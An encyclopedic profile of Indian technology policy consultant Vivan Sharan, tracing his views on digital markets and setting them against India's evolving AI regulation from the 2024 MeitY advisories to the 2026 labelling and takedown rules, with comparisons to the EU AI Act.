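# Vivan Sharan on regulating artificial intelligence in India

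## Vivan Sharan's work on digital policy, and the ways a country can regulate AI

Vivan Sharan is an Indian technology policy consultant and newspaper columnist, and a partner at Koan Advisory Group in New Delhi. He has written for years about how far the Indian state should steer digital markets, and lately about artificial intelligence. India has no single AI law. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy, and since 2023 it has tried letters to companies, voluntary guidelines and amendments to the rules for online platforms. Sharan called the approach so far "scattered and internally inconsistent" in *2025 and India's tech ambitions. What we got right and wrong*, a column published in ThePrint at the turn of 2026.

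### Career and clients

Sharan studied mathematics at St. Stephen's College in Delhi and economics at Edinburgh, and began his career as a trader in international markets. He moved into policy at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a New Delhi think tank, where he was chief executive of its Global Governance Initiative and later a visiting fellow. The titles of his ORF commentaries give a fair idea of his early views on policy. They include "Fix the economy, don't target big business" and "Government of India should not Make in India", a play on the government's manufacturing slogan.

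Sharan has published two books, *Wonked!: India in Search of an Economic Ideology* (2019) and *The Dazzle of the Digital* (2022), which is about India online. The International Institute of Communications' short biography, *Vivan Sharan*, credits him as co-author of the second.

According to *Vivan Sharan*, a profile from the India School on Internet Governance, he advises Fortune 500 companies, international organisations and governments. ORF's biography adds that this work takes up most of his time, and lists technology companies first among the clients. So when Sharan opposes a new duty on technology companies, its costs would fall on the kind of business that pays his firm. That is a reason to check which costs he counts and whose he leaves out. His objections could still be right, since whether a rule is workable doesn't depend on who complains about it, and neither profile links a column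 to a client. Consultancies also earn money from complicated rules, which complicates the incentive.

Sharan sits on the board of the Esya Centre, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. Its director, Meghna Bal, is also an adviser to Koan, according to her author page at ThePrint, *Posts by Meghna Bal*. If an Esya paper and a Koan column agree, they shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

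### The state and digital markets before generative AI

Sharan's columns from 2018 and 2019 are the best record of how he reasons, because many survive in full and in them he applied the same instincts to quite different markets.

In *Reinterpreting public interest broadcasting*, a column for the business daily Mint, Sharan (2018) opposed a plan by the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting to make private cable and satellite networks an outlet for live sports coverage, such as cricket, that rights owners had to share with Prasar Bharati, the public broadcaster. A 2007 law required them to share coverage of nationally important matches. In 2017 the Supreme Court limited that duty to Prasar Bharati's own networks, which reached about 30 million homes, compared with over 150 million for the private networks.

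Sharan argued that the matches were already free on the airwaves, so anyone who missed them had chosen a private network instead. If a paid channel and a free one carried the same match on the same network, he reasoned, advertisers would pay the rights owner less, and Prasar Bharati would collect a windfall without having taken any production risk. Because broadcasting rights brought in well over 85% of hockey and football revenues, the loss would hurt the sports as well as the broadcasters.

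The weak point is Sharan's claim about viewers. He called it "safe to assume" that a household paying for cable could easily add an antenna, but gave no survey or price. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his argument about advertising, because the ministry's plan could take a large audience away from the paid channel only if many cable homes weren't using an antenna. He could answer that this reflects taste rather than a lack of access, but then the size of the harm on each side is an empirical question that the column doesn't settle.

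In a January 2019 Mint column, he returned to his economic point about property, arguing against what he called "digital socialism", the idea that the state should treat data as a public good and redistribute its value. By then he had a visible connection to rights owners. An author's note from July 2018 describes him as steering Koan's advocacy and sitting on an industry confederation's media committee, and in March 2019 he wrote a blog post for the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body. The wider context was trade. In *India should now get its trade negotiation act together*, Sharan (2019) regretted India's exit from a large Asian trade pact, and in much of his writing from these years he treats openness to foreign capital and technology as India's main chance to build its own industries.

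Sharan argued against data-sharing mandates on the grounds that firms invest in collecting and organising data because they can profit from it. He said forced sharing would weaken that incentive and give an advantage to Chinese companies, which were used to state control and had the cash to absorb it. As evidence, he cited a figure that fewer than 10% of American manufacturing firms had filed for intellectual property, yet those firms accounted for 90% of the country's goods exports. This evidence is at best suggestive, because big firms both file more patents and export more, so the filings may not have caused the exports. It is even weaker evidence of what a data-sharing rule would do.

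Sharan does accept some rules that apply before a product goes on sale. In October 2018 he wrote for the news site Firstpost about cheap smartphones, mostly Chinese, whose makers kept prices low by loading the phones with other companies' apps, installing outdated operating systems and asking for many consents on one screen at first use. The apps collected data, sometimes from every device on a shared network, and the old operating systems received no security patches. He wrote that buyers would not fix this by shopping around, because they valued convenience and expected a known brand to look after their security.

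Sharan recommended quality standards for phones, with international security criteria as a template and industry helping to build the laboratories. He thought that a ban on bundling would raise prices more than politicians would accept. He also complained that a government scheme for mandatory certification and testing was running late because India lacked the facilities. This was binding regulation of a consumer technology before its release, and he wanted the state to get better at it. It seems to differ from the cricket case because here he could name the harm, explain why the market had not fixed it, and point to a test that someone could run.

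He applied much the same standard to social media. When a parliamentary committee summoned Twitter in early 2019 over alleged political censorship, Sharan and his Koan colleague Trishi Jindal criticised both the company and the government in Mint. Twitter had reportedly said that nobody who represented it publicly in India made enforcement decisions, and Sharan and Jindal wanted global companies to give local executives real authority. They faulted the government for seeking remedies before it had produced an official account of how online rumours set off lynch mobs or who paid for misinformation campaigns.

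Their preferred model was a code of practice that nine online video companies had adopted that January. "Prescriptive government regulation almost always leads to excessive censorship", they wrote, but they gave no examples. The code was a few weeks old, too new to be evidence that self-regulation worked any better.

### The choices open to any country

A government that wants to regulate AI has to decide how widely each rule applies, whether it is compulsory, and whether it takes effect before a product reaches users or after someone is hurt. These choices can be made separately, though people tend to assume that a broad law must also be strict. The phone certification that Sharan wanted, for example, was narrow in scope but compulsory, and it applied before phones reached users.

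A horizontal law, such as the EU AI Act, covers AI in every sector. It can reach a general-purpose chatbot that gives medical, legal and financial advice and so doesn't fall under any one regulator. However, the same wording has to fit both a film recommendation and a loan refusal. Sectoral regulation leaves the rules to the regulator of each field, so the central bank, for example, decides what a lender may do with an automated credit score. The bank knows what a bad loan decision looks like, but it may not know how the scoring model works. This approach therefore depends heavily on technical staff, whom regulators may not have.

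India does not yet have a single AI statute. According to Chambers and Partners' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), existing laws apply depending on the nature of the AI system, and a proposed Digital India Act, which would cover AI among many other subjects, has been in draft since 2023. In *India's AI Reckoning*, Jain and Tiwari (2026) call for comprehensive legislation with worker protection as one of its main aims, a concern that isn't clearly the responsibility of a banking or telecoms regulator.

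Rules also differ in legal force. Breaking a binding rule carries a penalty or some other legal consequence. A voluntary standard is quicker to write and correct, but firms that follow it bear costs that less careful competitors can avoid. Indian ministries also use a third instrument, the advisory, which is a letter telling firms how the ministry expects them to meet duties they already have. Lawyers dispute whether advisories are binding. A company that ignores one risks a court agreeing with the ministry's reading of the underlying duty, and many companies prefer not to take that risk. MeitY's best-known AI advisories date from March 2024.

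Rules can also differ in timing, applying before an AI system is released or after it causes harm. Checks before release, which can go as far as prior permission (government approval before a firm may offer a model to users), make most sense when a harm would be severe or hard to undo. They also delay harmless products and require officials to know what to look for. Acting after harm avoids the delay and lets courts and regulators deal with what actually happened. But it relies on someone acting in reasonable time and on victims being able to show what injured them, which is hard for a job applicant who never learns that software rejected the application.

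Light-touch regulation usually combines few binding duties before release with reliance on existing law, voluntary standards and action after harm. MeitY favours a "light touch approach", according to Carnegie India (2024), which also found several competing views inside the government and blamed them for the government's fragmented policy. A country with strict privacy, consumer and liability laws can regulate AI substantially even without AI-specific laws, but the same approach leaves much less protection where those laws are weak or courts are slow.

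### Intermediaries and safe harbour

India's first measures on AI-made content used an existing legal category, the intermediary, instead of creating a new one for AI companies. An intermediary is a service that stores or transmits content for other people, such as a social network. The Information Technology Act, 2000 protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, as long as they meet set duties. This protection is called safe harbour. The main list of those duties is in the IT Rules of 2021.

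Suppose someone uploads a forged video in which a shopkeeper confesses to fraud. The shopkeeper can sue the uploader, if he can find him. Safe harbour normally protects the social network from liability, provided it has met its duties, such as obeying a valid order to take the video down. If it hasn't, the shopkeeper can sue the network too, though he still has to prove his case. A platform carrying many millions of posts can't argue each one on its merits, so the threat of losing safe harbour is usually enough to make it comply.

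The ministry can therefore add a condition to the IT Rules, or issue an advisory on how it interprets the existing ones, without asking Parliament for a new AI law. It took the advisory route on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas describes an advisory that asked intermediaries to make users aware of the consequences of sharing false content, and argues that the platforms' neutral role needs protecting in the process.

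A draft labelling rule in 2025 took the first route. It would have made large social media intermediaries ask users whether an upload was AI-made and take "reasonable" technical measures to verify the answer. Takshashila Institution's *Do deepfakes need separate regulations* (2025) objected that nobody could tell what counted as reasonable. When safe harbour depends on such a vague standard, a platform unsure whether it complies will tend to check and remove too much.

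This method of regulation also fits some AI companies badly. Unlike a social network, which passes on what its users made, a chatbot composes the answer itself, so it is far from clear that its developer is storing or transmitting anyone else's content.

Sharan has long liked the bargain behind safe harbour. In August 2018, he and Sidharth Deb wrote in Mint criticising a draft data protection bill for placing the heaviest duties of care on every business handling data. The bill borrowed from a theory by the American scholar Jack Balkin, who reserved those duties for companies with a wide effect on society, such as search engines and social networks. Balkin had also suggested that companies could volunteer for greater responsibility in return for legal benefits, much as platforms do under safe harbour, and Sharan and Deb wanted that flexibility across Indian technology law. In his column for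 ThePrint more than seven years later, Sharan described the platforms' protections as resting on "reasonable due diligence, not prior restraint or exhaustive attribution".

### His signed writing on AI

Sharan often comments on technology, but he has published only two signed pieces on AI, one of them with a co-author.

In *India Needs a Specialized Cadre for Truly Effective AI Governance*, a column published in Mint on 15 January 2025, Ajai Garg and Sharan (2025) responded to a government report on AI governance. They praised the report for favouring innovation and for not being too prescriptive, but objected to its plan for a central committee with a technical secretariat. They wanted sectoral experts working across government institutions. Sharan had already complained in June 2018 that India lacked specialists to negotiate on e-commerce.

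The other piece is the column for ThePrint, which he signed alone. It has no visible date, but its text suggests it was written at the turn of 2026. It covers AI alongside gaming, streaming and online fraud. Sharan opposed compulsory watermarks on AI-made content and a proposal for officials to set the price of copyrighted material used in AI training.

His profiles mention the Hindustan Times, but no signed column on AI from that newspaper has been found. Storyboard18's *The unintended consequences of regulating User-Generated Content* includes a summary of his technology policy outlook for the 2024 general election that doesn't mention AI. ThePrint also runs a series with Koan that includes at least two more articles on AI. One warns against simply following a Californian bill and a United Nations compact, and the other criticizes a three-hour deadline for removing content. ThePrint's series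 index names no authors, so neither article is evidence of Sharan's own views. Nothing he signed in 2023 or 2024 is known to deal with AI, so there is no known record of what he thought of the government's first AI measures when it took them.

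## 2023 and 2024: permission before release in India, and Europe's AI Act

In April 2023 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who heads MeitY, told Parliament that the government had no plans to regulate the growth of AI. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) quote his statement in *India’s Advance on AI Regulation*, and the law firm BTG Advaya (2024) reports several similar assurances. The word "growth" left room for rules about harm, and Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, says that within about two months the government had shifted to talking about "risk-based, no-harm" regulation. Mehra, who teaches at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, wanted the government to wait because he expected a comprehensive law to go out of date quickly.

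MeitY's first formal step was the deepfake advisory of December 2023. The law firm JSA dates it to the 23rd, while Mondaq's *AI In The Spotlight* (2024) gives the 26th. It told intermediaries to explain to users which content the IT Rules already prohibit. Complying meant adding some notices and pop-ups, and the advisory stayed close to platforms' existing duties.

### Two weeks in March 2024

The advisory of 1 March 2024, issued weeks before a general election, went much further. JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) links it to a row over Google's chatbot Gemini, whose answer to a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi the government considered unlawful.

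MeitY addressed the letter to "intermediaries" and "platforms", which had to get the government's explicit permission before offering any "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI model to users in India. They also had to label such a model to warn users that its answers might be wrong. According to King Stubb & Kasiva's *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms* (2024), synthetic media and text needed a unique identifier or metadata to make them easy to recognise. Firms also had to ensure that their systems did not discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. AI Spectrum India notes that the letter was oddly demanding for an advisory. It told firms to comply immediately and to report to MeitY within 15 days.

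The letter did not specify how much testing was enough. The large language models behind chatbots can give different answers to the same question, and sometimes give fluent but false ones. On an ordinary reading of "unreliable", every chatbot in the country needed permission, including one that a student had built on a free model and put on a website. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the letter "a rushed foray into AI regulation".

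On 4 March Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, posted on X that the advisory was aimed at large technology firms and would not apply to start-ups, although its text contained no such limit.

On 15 March MeitY replaced the letter. The new version dropped the requirement for government permission, and Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, another law firm, found that it also dropped the request for a status report. It kept the label warning users about unreliable output and the duties on discrimination and elections. ELP (2024) reads one paragraph as making firms responsible for stopping users from sharing unlawful content through their AI models, which is a heavy duty. Ikigai Law, which had gathered AI entrepreneurs in Bengaluru on 5 March to discuss legal hurdles, later described the revision as exempting start-ups, although it had removed the permission requirement for everyone.

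Nachiappan (2024), in *India’s Nimble AI Approach*, saw the withdrawal as a sign of agility, while Singh and Giridhar (2024), in *From Brussels to New Delhi*, called India's approach "reactive and ad-hoc". Both descriptions fit, because MeitY had made the rule by letter, without a draft or a vote, and so could take it back in a fortnight. A public draft would have been slower, but commenters would probably have raised the problem with the word "unreliable" in the first week, before any firm had to decide whether to pull a product.

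### What a letter and a post can require

Lawyers had trouble working out whom the first letter bound. The Information Technology Act defines an intermediary, but Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* points out that neither the Act nor the IT Rules define a "platform". Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan could not see how a platform that was not an intermediary could be liable. MeitY based its advisories on the due diligence that intermediaries owe under the IT Rules, and an intermediary that fails in that diligence usually loses safe harbour. A company whose chatbot writes its own answers may never have had safe harbour, so the permission requirement had its weakest legal basis against the companies that had provoked it.

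The legal basis for the duty was also in question. The Act allows the government to make rules, which it must publish officially and lay before Parliament. An advisory skips both steps. That is acceptable if it only explains an existing duty, as the December one more or less did, but no existing rule required anyone to get a model approved. As late as 12 March, the text was not yet on MeitY's website, according to lawyers quoted in DataGuidance's *India* (2024).

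Chandrasekhar's post on X made things easier for start-ups in practice but left the law less clear. A start-up in trouble could have cited the post as evidence of how officials intended to act, but the post did not amend the advisory and would not have bound a court hearing a claim from someone else. It also left "large" undefined. The IT Rules already set a threshold for large social networks of five million registered users in India, which the advisory could have adopted in one sentence.

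The Quint worried that officials could favour some companies over others because the letter gave no criteria for granting permission, and that a government facing an election would be deciding which chatbots could answer questions about that election. An essay from CeRAI (2024), a research centre for responsible AI, proposed a less intrusive way to address unreliability, in which companies report their internal test results for independent experts to evaluate. This leaves the release decision with the company, but it works only if companies report bad results as well as good ones.

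### Sharan after the 2024 election

Sharan has no known signed piece on the EU AI Act, and his closest column to the March episode is about music. In an April 2019 Mint piece, which Koan Advisory (2019) reposted on its blog, he wrote about Spotify's attempt to use a clause in Indian copyright law that lets broadcasters play a work without the owner's consent for a set royalty. Parliament had limited the clause to broadcasting, but in 2016 a government department issued an "Office Memorandum" that seemed to extend it to internet streaming.

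Sharan argued that streaming lacked the features that might justify the clause, since it uses no scarce public spectrum and listeners can change services at almost no cost. He concluded that Parliament should redraft the law before courts or departments redefined the public interest for it. The 1 March advisory is similar in that officials used a letter to add something the statute doesn't contain. One could reasonably guess that he disliked it, though most of the 2019 column is directed at judges and its reasons are specific to music. The column doesn't address whether an AI model should face checks before release, and Sharan had accepted such checks for cheap smartphones six months earlier.

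Sharan (2024), in *India's 2024 General Election*, a column of 10 June, surveyed technology policy just after the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) lost its outright majority and came to depend on allies. The column does not discuss AI, but several of its arguments concern how India makes technology rules in general, and these can be tested against what happened in March.

Sharan's main argument was that the new government "will have to adopt more deliberative methods". He said the BJP had used its majority to rush technology laws through Parliament. The data protection bill of 2023 had passed in 53 minutes, and the telecoms bill had passed while two-thirds of the opposition was absent. He expected allies and state governments to have more say under the new government.

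The premises are sound, but the conclusion holds only for bills. A government can amend the IT Rules without a majority in Parliament, and sending an advisory requires even less. Sharan partly saw this, since in the same column he predicted more amendments to the IT Rules because tougher regulation of social media had wide political support. The labelling rules of 2026 were later introduced that way. So the coalition could make Parliament slower and more careful while most of the rules about AI were written elsewhere. Sharan came closer to the problem when he wrote that blocking online content needed "parliamentary sanction" to avoid overreach. If he is right about web pages, the same seems true of chatbots, though he did not make the comparison.

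Sharan also defended the division of power between ministries. He wrote that government bodies take time to build expertise in a field, and that mergers put this expertise at risk. He recalled that the BJP had abolished seven appellate tribunals in 2017 by merging them into others. He expected further mergers to stall because a coalition has to find ministries for its partners. He thought this was "arguably" in the public interest and also gave technology companies more flexibility to navigate between ministries with competing agendas.

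The point about expertise is a good one, and it is consistent with his and Garg's later request, in January 2025, for sectoral specialists. Flexibility helps companies, some of which pay his firm, but it can hurt everyone else if a company facing a difficult regulator can find a friendlier one.

He was less convinced by big new statutes. He called the draft Digital Competition Bill "broad and prescriptive" and thought it unlikely to pass without a clearer public-interest justification. He thought "design challenges" had delayed the Digital India Act, which ORF (2025) traces to principles in a 2018 national AI strategy. The Act, in his view, might not resurface for another year or two, now that its champion, Chandrasekhar, was out of office. That forecast has held up well and was, if anything, optimistic. The delay stalled the one pending bill that could have written AI duties into law, so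 the government was likely to keep using advisories and rule amendments instead.

### Europe's tiers and a loan application

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, two days before MeitY dropped its permission requirement. The Act sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a few uses outright, and Policy Circle's *EU’s AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks* gives social scoring and emotion recognition in classrooms or workplaces as examples. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, are legal but carry detailed duties before and after release. For a lighter tier, the Act requires disclosure, so a chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes need a label. Most other software, such as a spam filter, carries almost no new duties. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, which can serve almost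 any use.

Suppose a software company builds a model that scores people who apply for personal loans, and a bank buys it. The AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and divides the legal duties between the two firms.

The software company has most of the duties before release. It has to identify what could go wrong, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the model so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. It must then assess its own compliance, sign a declaration and register the model in an EU database, but no official approves the model in advance. Before first using the model, the bank must assess the likely effect on people's fundamental rights and send the result to the authority. Once the model is running, trained bank staff must oversee it, and the bank must tell applicants that it is using the model. A rejected applicant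 can ask for an explanation of the model's role in the decision. If something goes seriously wrong, the software company must report it.

In India in 2024, the same bank answered to the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, while the software company answered mainly to the bank that had hired it, through their contract. The Reserve Bank's 2022 digital lending guidelines required a lender to record an applicant's age, occupation and income before making a loan, so that an auditor could check how it had judged creditworthiness. An app could collect only the data it needed, and only with consent. An older code of fair practice also required a bank to state in writing its main reasons for refusing a loan. A borrower who complained about a digital loan and got no answer within 30 days could go to an ombudsman.

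None of this mentions AI, and all of it would apply if a bank clerk did the calculations by hand. It also leaves gaps. For example, an auditor can see what income the applicant declared but not why the model weighted it as it did. In August 2024 the central bank proposed to address that directly, in draft rules that would have required lenders to have their credit models independently validated before use and reviewed at least once a year. The draft was issued for consultation and bound no one. If the central bank had adopted it, a sectoral regulator would have made checks before use compulsory for lenders without an AI law.

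The advisory of 1 March looks poorly targeted compared with these European rules. It required the Government of India's approval for a chatbot that wrote birthday poems, but almost certainly not for a model a bank used to score its own applicants, because the bank was not passing on anyone else's content. Such a model could lead the bank to refuse someone credit. Europe's priorities are easier to defend, even for someone who objects to its paperwork.

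The paperwork has critics, including some at Sharan's own firm. ThePrint's *India must weigh its interests in AI carefully*, a 2024 article by unnamed Koan employees, calls the Act a "European folly" and says that high-risk systems need prior approval. That is wrong for the loan model, because the software company does its own certification, but outside assessors must approve some other products, such as many medical devices that contain AI. The article is more persuasive when it argues that laws are hard to correct. India took until 2023 to replace a telegraph act of 1885, and the article favours technical standards, which experts can revise more quickly.

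But the Act also relies on technical standards. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) explain that standards written by industry-led organisations would guide companies through the Act's requirements. They warn that these standards must be detailed enough to give legal clarity while leaving room for new technology. For example, companies will find it hard to plan for a duty to check training data for bias until a standard defines an adequate check.

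The standards ran late. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in July 2026 the National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The delay supports the critics who said that Europe had legislated before it knew how firms would comply.

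The duties have not yet applied to anyone, so delaying them is not evidence that they do more harm than good. The EU also amended the Act within two years of its entry into force, which does not fit the warning about laws that nobody can correct. The delay does leave borrowers with less protection. The Act largely spares systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly, so a later start leaves more old models outside the rules.

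Ajay Kumar, a former senior official in India's defence and IT ministries, thought India should worry more about regulating AI too late than too early. In *Regulation.ai@India*, a Business Standard column of 19 September, Kumar (2024) pointed out that the EU had brought in its general data protection law in 2018 and India had taken nearly five more years. Europe had now led again, with an act meant to prevent harm from uncontrolled AI. Kumar argued that if India took as long this time, people would go unprotected while the technology spread, so it "must not delay" comprehensive regulation.

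His history is, if anything, too kind to the government. India's data protection act, which Sharan had complained went through in 53 minutes, passed in August 2023. When he wrote, more than a year later, the rules needed to run it were still not in force. Rushing the bill had so far done nothing for the people whose data it was meant to protect. That weakens the case for hurrying an AI bill, although it does not answer Kumar's point about what happens to people in the meantime.

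Kumar wanted standards specific to each sector, not a copy of the European law or a new corps of inspectors, so his position is close to Sharan's. They seem to disagree about whether sectoral regulators will act without a statute that requires it. The central bank's draft on credit models suggests that a strong regulator might. But job applicants have no equivalent of the central bank, which makes Kumar's argument much harder to dismiss in their case. Officials have since moved some way towards his position. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, describes signals of a possible shift to AI-specific legislation.

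## 2025 and 2026: voluntary guidelines, labelling rules and the move towards an AI law

On 5 November 2025 MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which committed India to regulating AI without a separate law "at this stage". A committee that the ministry had set up in July drafted them. It saw no need for such a law yet because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of the risks. Eight months later S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary who had signed the foreword, said the government would start drafting an AI law.

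### How the Guidelines work

The committee adapted its seven principles from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a Reserve Bank committee. Under six of them, AI should earn people's trust, leave humans in control as far as possible, treat people fairly, and be safe and robust, someone identifiable should answer for what a system does, and users and regulators should get an explanation they can follow. Few governments would object to these six. The seventh, "Innovation over Restraint", is more open to dispute because it puts responsible innovation before caution, other things being equal.

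The principles are not binding. The committee proposed regulating how people use AI rather than the technology itself, with each sectoral regulator using its existing powers to deal with AI in its own field. Companies are supposed to adopt voluntary commitments, publish transparency reports and give users a way to complain. The committee advised regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes", but it also expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matures. Its action plan starts with new institutions and an Indian method of assessing risk, followed by common standards, amended laws and a system for recording AI incidents, and finally new laws.

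An AI Governance Group would coordinate the ministries and regulators, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The AI Safety Institute would do the technical work, such as testing and drafting standards. Enforcement would stay with the sectoral regulators. According to Nadkarni, the government set up the coordinating body in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group.

This approach does little for job applicants, who have no sectoral regulator. If a firm's ranking software gives lower scores to applicants from certain districts, the firm can choose whether to publish a transparency report.

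In PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, officials concede that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that companies need meaningful pressure to comply. They add that it is unclear how developers, deployers and users should share liability. The framework therefore depends on prompt enforcement by regulators who understand the systems they oversee, but the committee listed limited regulatory capacity among India's constraints.

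The committee gives the best reply, that a voluntary measure can become mandatory once regulators know what works. That order is sensible if someone collects evidence in the meantime, but the committee left the incident system for the medium term. Garg and Sharan had asked for specialists across government, which would help here. They got sectoral enforcement and a promise of training for officials, along with a central committee of the kind they had opposed.

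### Sharan at the turn of 2026

Sharan's column for ThePrint came out about two months after the Guidelines and doesn't mention them. He bases his charge of inconsistency on the draft labelling rule and a plan to pay copyright owners, both of which were still open proposals at the time.

The copyright plan came from the government's industry department. Under it, a government-appointed committee would set the royalty rates, and courts could review them (Storyboard18, *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6*, 2026). Sharan called the report proposing such rate-setting "deeply regressive" and argued that market mechanisms evolve faster than government mandates. He took the same position on Spotify in 2019, when he opposed extending a fixed royalty to music streaming.

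Sharan doesn't explain how the market would work. A large news archive can negotiate with an AI company, but a developer training on millions of works won't bargain with every small publisher and poet, and an official rate is one way to get them paid. In July 2026, after he wrote, the Delhi High Court refused interim relief to the news agency ANI against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Nadkarni reports the court's preliminary finding that storing ANI's work to train models fell within an exception in copyright law. If that finding stands, copyright owners will have little to sell. Parliament could still give them a right to payment, but Sharan's market would work only if they could also refuse to let developers use their work.

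The department has not settled the matter either. It had promised a second working paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not prepared it.

Sharan also used the 2025 ban on real-money gaming as a warning. He accepted that addiction, fraud and money laundering were serious concerns, but said that the banned games had helped fund the rest of the industry, which would not recover easily. His economic argument is plausible but less useful as a guide to AI regulation, because banning a whole line of business is far more severe than requiring labels on videos.

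His passage on online fraud weighs against leaving each regulator to its own field. In a "digital arrest" scam, a caller posing as the police frightens someone into transferring money. The bank sees a payment, the telecom company a spoofed call, and the messaging platform a breach of its policies. Sharan wrote that the scam succeeds "because it lives in the gaps in between", and he wanted a new institution, working across government, to fight financial crime.

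Much AI-enabled harm is fragmented in the same way. If the caller uses a cloned voice, the cloning software is one more fragment that nobody in the chain can see. Sharan could fairly reply that he wanted a body with a definite job, dealing with a specific crime, and that a general AI committee has no such job. But he would still be conceding that sectoral regulation needs something above it when a harm crosses sectors.

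### Labels and the three-hour deadline

MeitY amended the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, giving platforms ten days to rebuild their upload processes before the changes took effect on 20 February. The ministry had advised regulators in November 2025 to avoid heavy compliance regimes. The amendment therefore seemed to strengthen Sharan's complaint about inconsistency, which he had made weeks earlier.

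The amendments deal with "synthetically generated information", meaning AI-made or AI-altered content that appears real. This includes deepfakes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Social media platforms with more than five million users must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers using technical measures. These measures must be "reasonable and proportionate", according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The platforms must label synthetic content before it goes live.

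The draft would also have required the label to cover at least 10% of the screen. MeitY dropped that requirement after companies complained, and the label now only has to be prominent and easy to notice. The change removed the clumsiest part of the rules Sharan criticised, but the basic duty he called "impractical" remains.

He was probably half right about that. AMCHAM India, the American business lobby in India, welcomed the rules in *Trust, Traceability, and Transparency* (2026) and said its members had long supported labels and embedded metadata, which is information inside a file about where it came from. A trade body has reasons to be polite about rules that bind its members, but it would be unlikely to praise rules they could not follow. But a fraudster can use a tool that adds no metadata, or remove it with a screen recording, and then tell the platform that the clip is real. The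 platform then has to rely on detection software that makes mistakes.

Srishti Joshi, a manager at Koan, raised a different objection in the firm's series with ThePrint. She wrote that labels may make content more transparent but do little to change how persuasive it is. She compared them to energy labels on appliances, which can take decades to affect what people buy. If she is right, the benefit of labelling is smaller than MeitY hopes, even where it works perfectly. A label might still help a journalist checking a clip or a victim trying to get one removed.

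The second change got more attention. Platforms used to have 36 hours to remove unlawful content after an official order, and they now have three. The limit is two hours for intimate images shared without consent, according to Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* (2026). Policy Circle defends the change, arguing that most of the harm comes early. After 36 hours, other people have already copied the content and uploaded it again.

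ThePrint's *India's AI rules risk curbing lawful content. Three-hour takedown policy is unprecedented* (2026) is the series' reply to that. The unnamed Koan staff who wrote it accept that speed matters for deepfakes, but object that the three-hour deadline covers every kind of illegal content, synthetic or not, and was missing from the draft MeitY put out for comment. They note that the EU requires platforms to take down terrorist material within an hour of an order, but sets no single deadline for all illegal content.

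They also cite a German law that threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million. Studies found that 99.7% of the comments deleted on Facebook, and 98.9% of those deleted on YouTube, were lawful. These figures don't measure how much platforms deleted because of the law, since they also count lawful comments removed as spam or for breaking the platforms' own rules.

The German comparison also mixes up two risks. A platform that must judge posts for itself will tend to delete too much, and the Koan paper says the new rules increase that pressure by expecting large platforms to act on complaints and on what their own monitoring finds. The three-hour deadline applies after an official has already judged the post, and the risk there is that the platform has less time to notice if the official is wrong.

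If the police order a platform to remove a real video of a policeman taking a bribe, claiming it is a deepfake, a three-hour limit gives the platform little time to find someone who reads the language, look into the claim and decide whether to defy the police. It has almost no reason to take that risk. How often this happens will depend on who can send orders. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) describes a Home Ministry portal, formalised in October 2025, through which many agencies and state governments can issue removal notices with little transparency and few safeguards. The three-hour limit would be much easier to defend if an independent body reviewed the orders soon afterwards.

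Rohit Kumar of The Quantum Hub, a policy consultancy, suggested to ThePrint that platforms and regulators should focus on stopping synthetic content from going viral, because removing one link does little once the content has spread. Slowing the spread of a suspicious clip is also easier to undo than deleting it. ThePrint reported that MeitY's Deepak Goel said at an AI summit in Delhi that month that the aim was to empower individuals, not to penalise platforms.

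On 30 March MeitY published more draft amendments (Khaitan & Co, *Global AI Brief*, 2026). Rachana Rautray, a partner at JSA, argued that these would make the ministry's advisories legally binding and seriously weaken safe harbour. In 2024 companies could dispute whether the letter demanding permission for AI models had any legal force. Under the draft, an intermediary that ignored such a letter could lose safe harbour, even though Parliament and the public had never seen the letter.

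Existing provisions already give MeitY considerable leverage. In mid-2026, officials feared that criminals would use WhatsApp's new optional usernames to impersonate people. The ministry gave the company three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under the safe harbour rules, and asked it to delay the Indian launch until officials had finished consulting. Nadkarni notes that the episode led people to ask whether safe harbour had become a way of approving products before launch. Usernames do not involve AI, but the same method would work on an AI feature inside a messaging app.

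### From "not needed" to a promised law

As late as 19 December 2025, the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law covering every sector. exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook* (2026) reported the first clear sign of a change on 10 June 2026, when Vaishnaw said that AI might need new legislation. He pointed out that the Information Technology Act dated from 2000. Krishnan announced on 9 July that consultation and drafting would begin.

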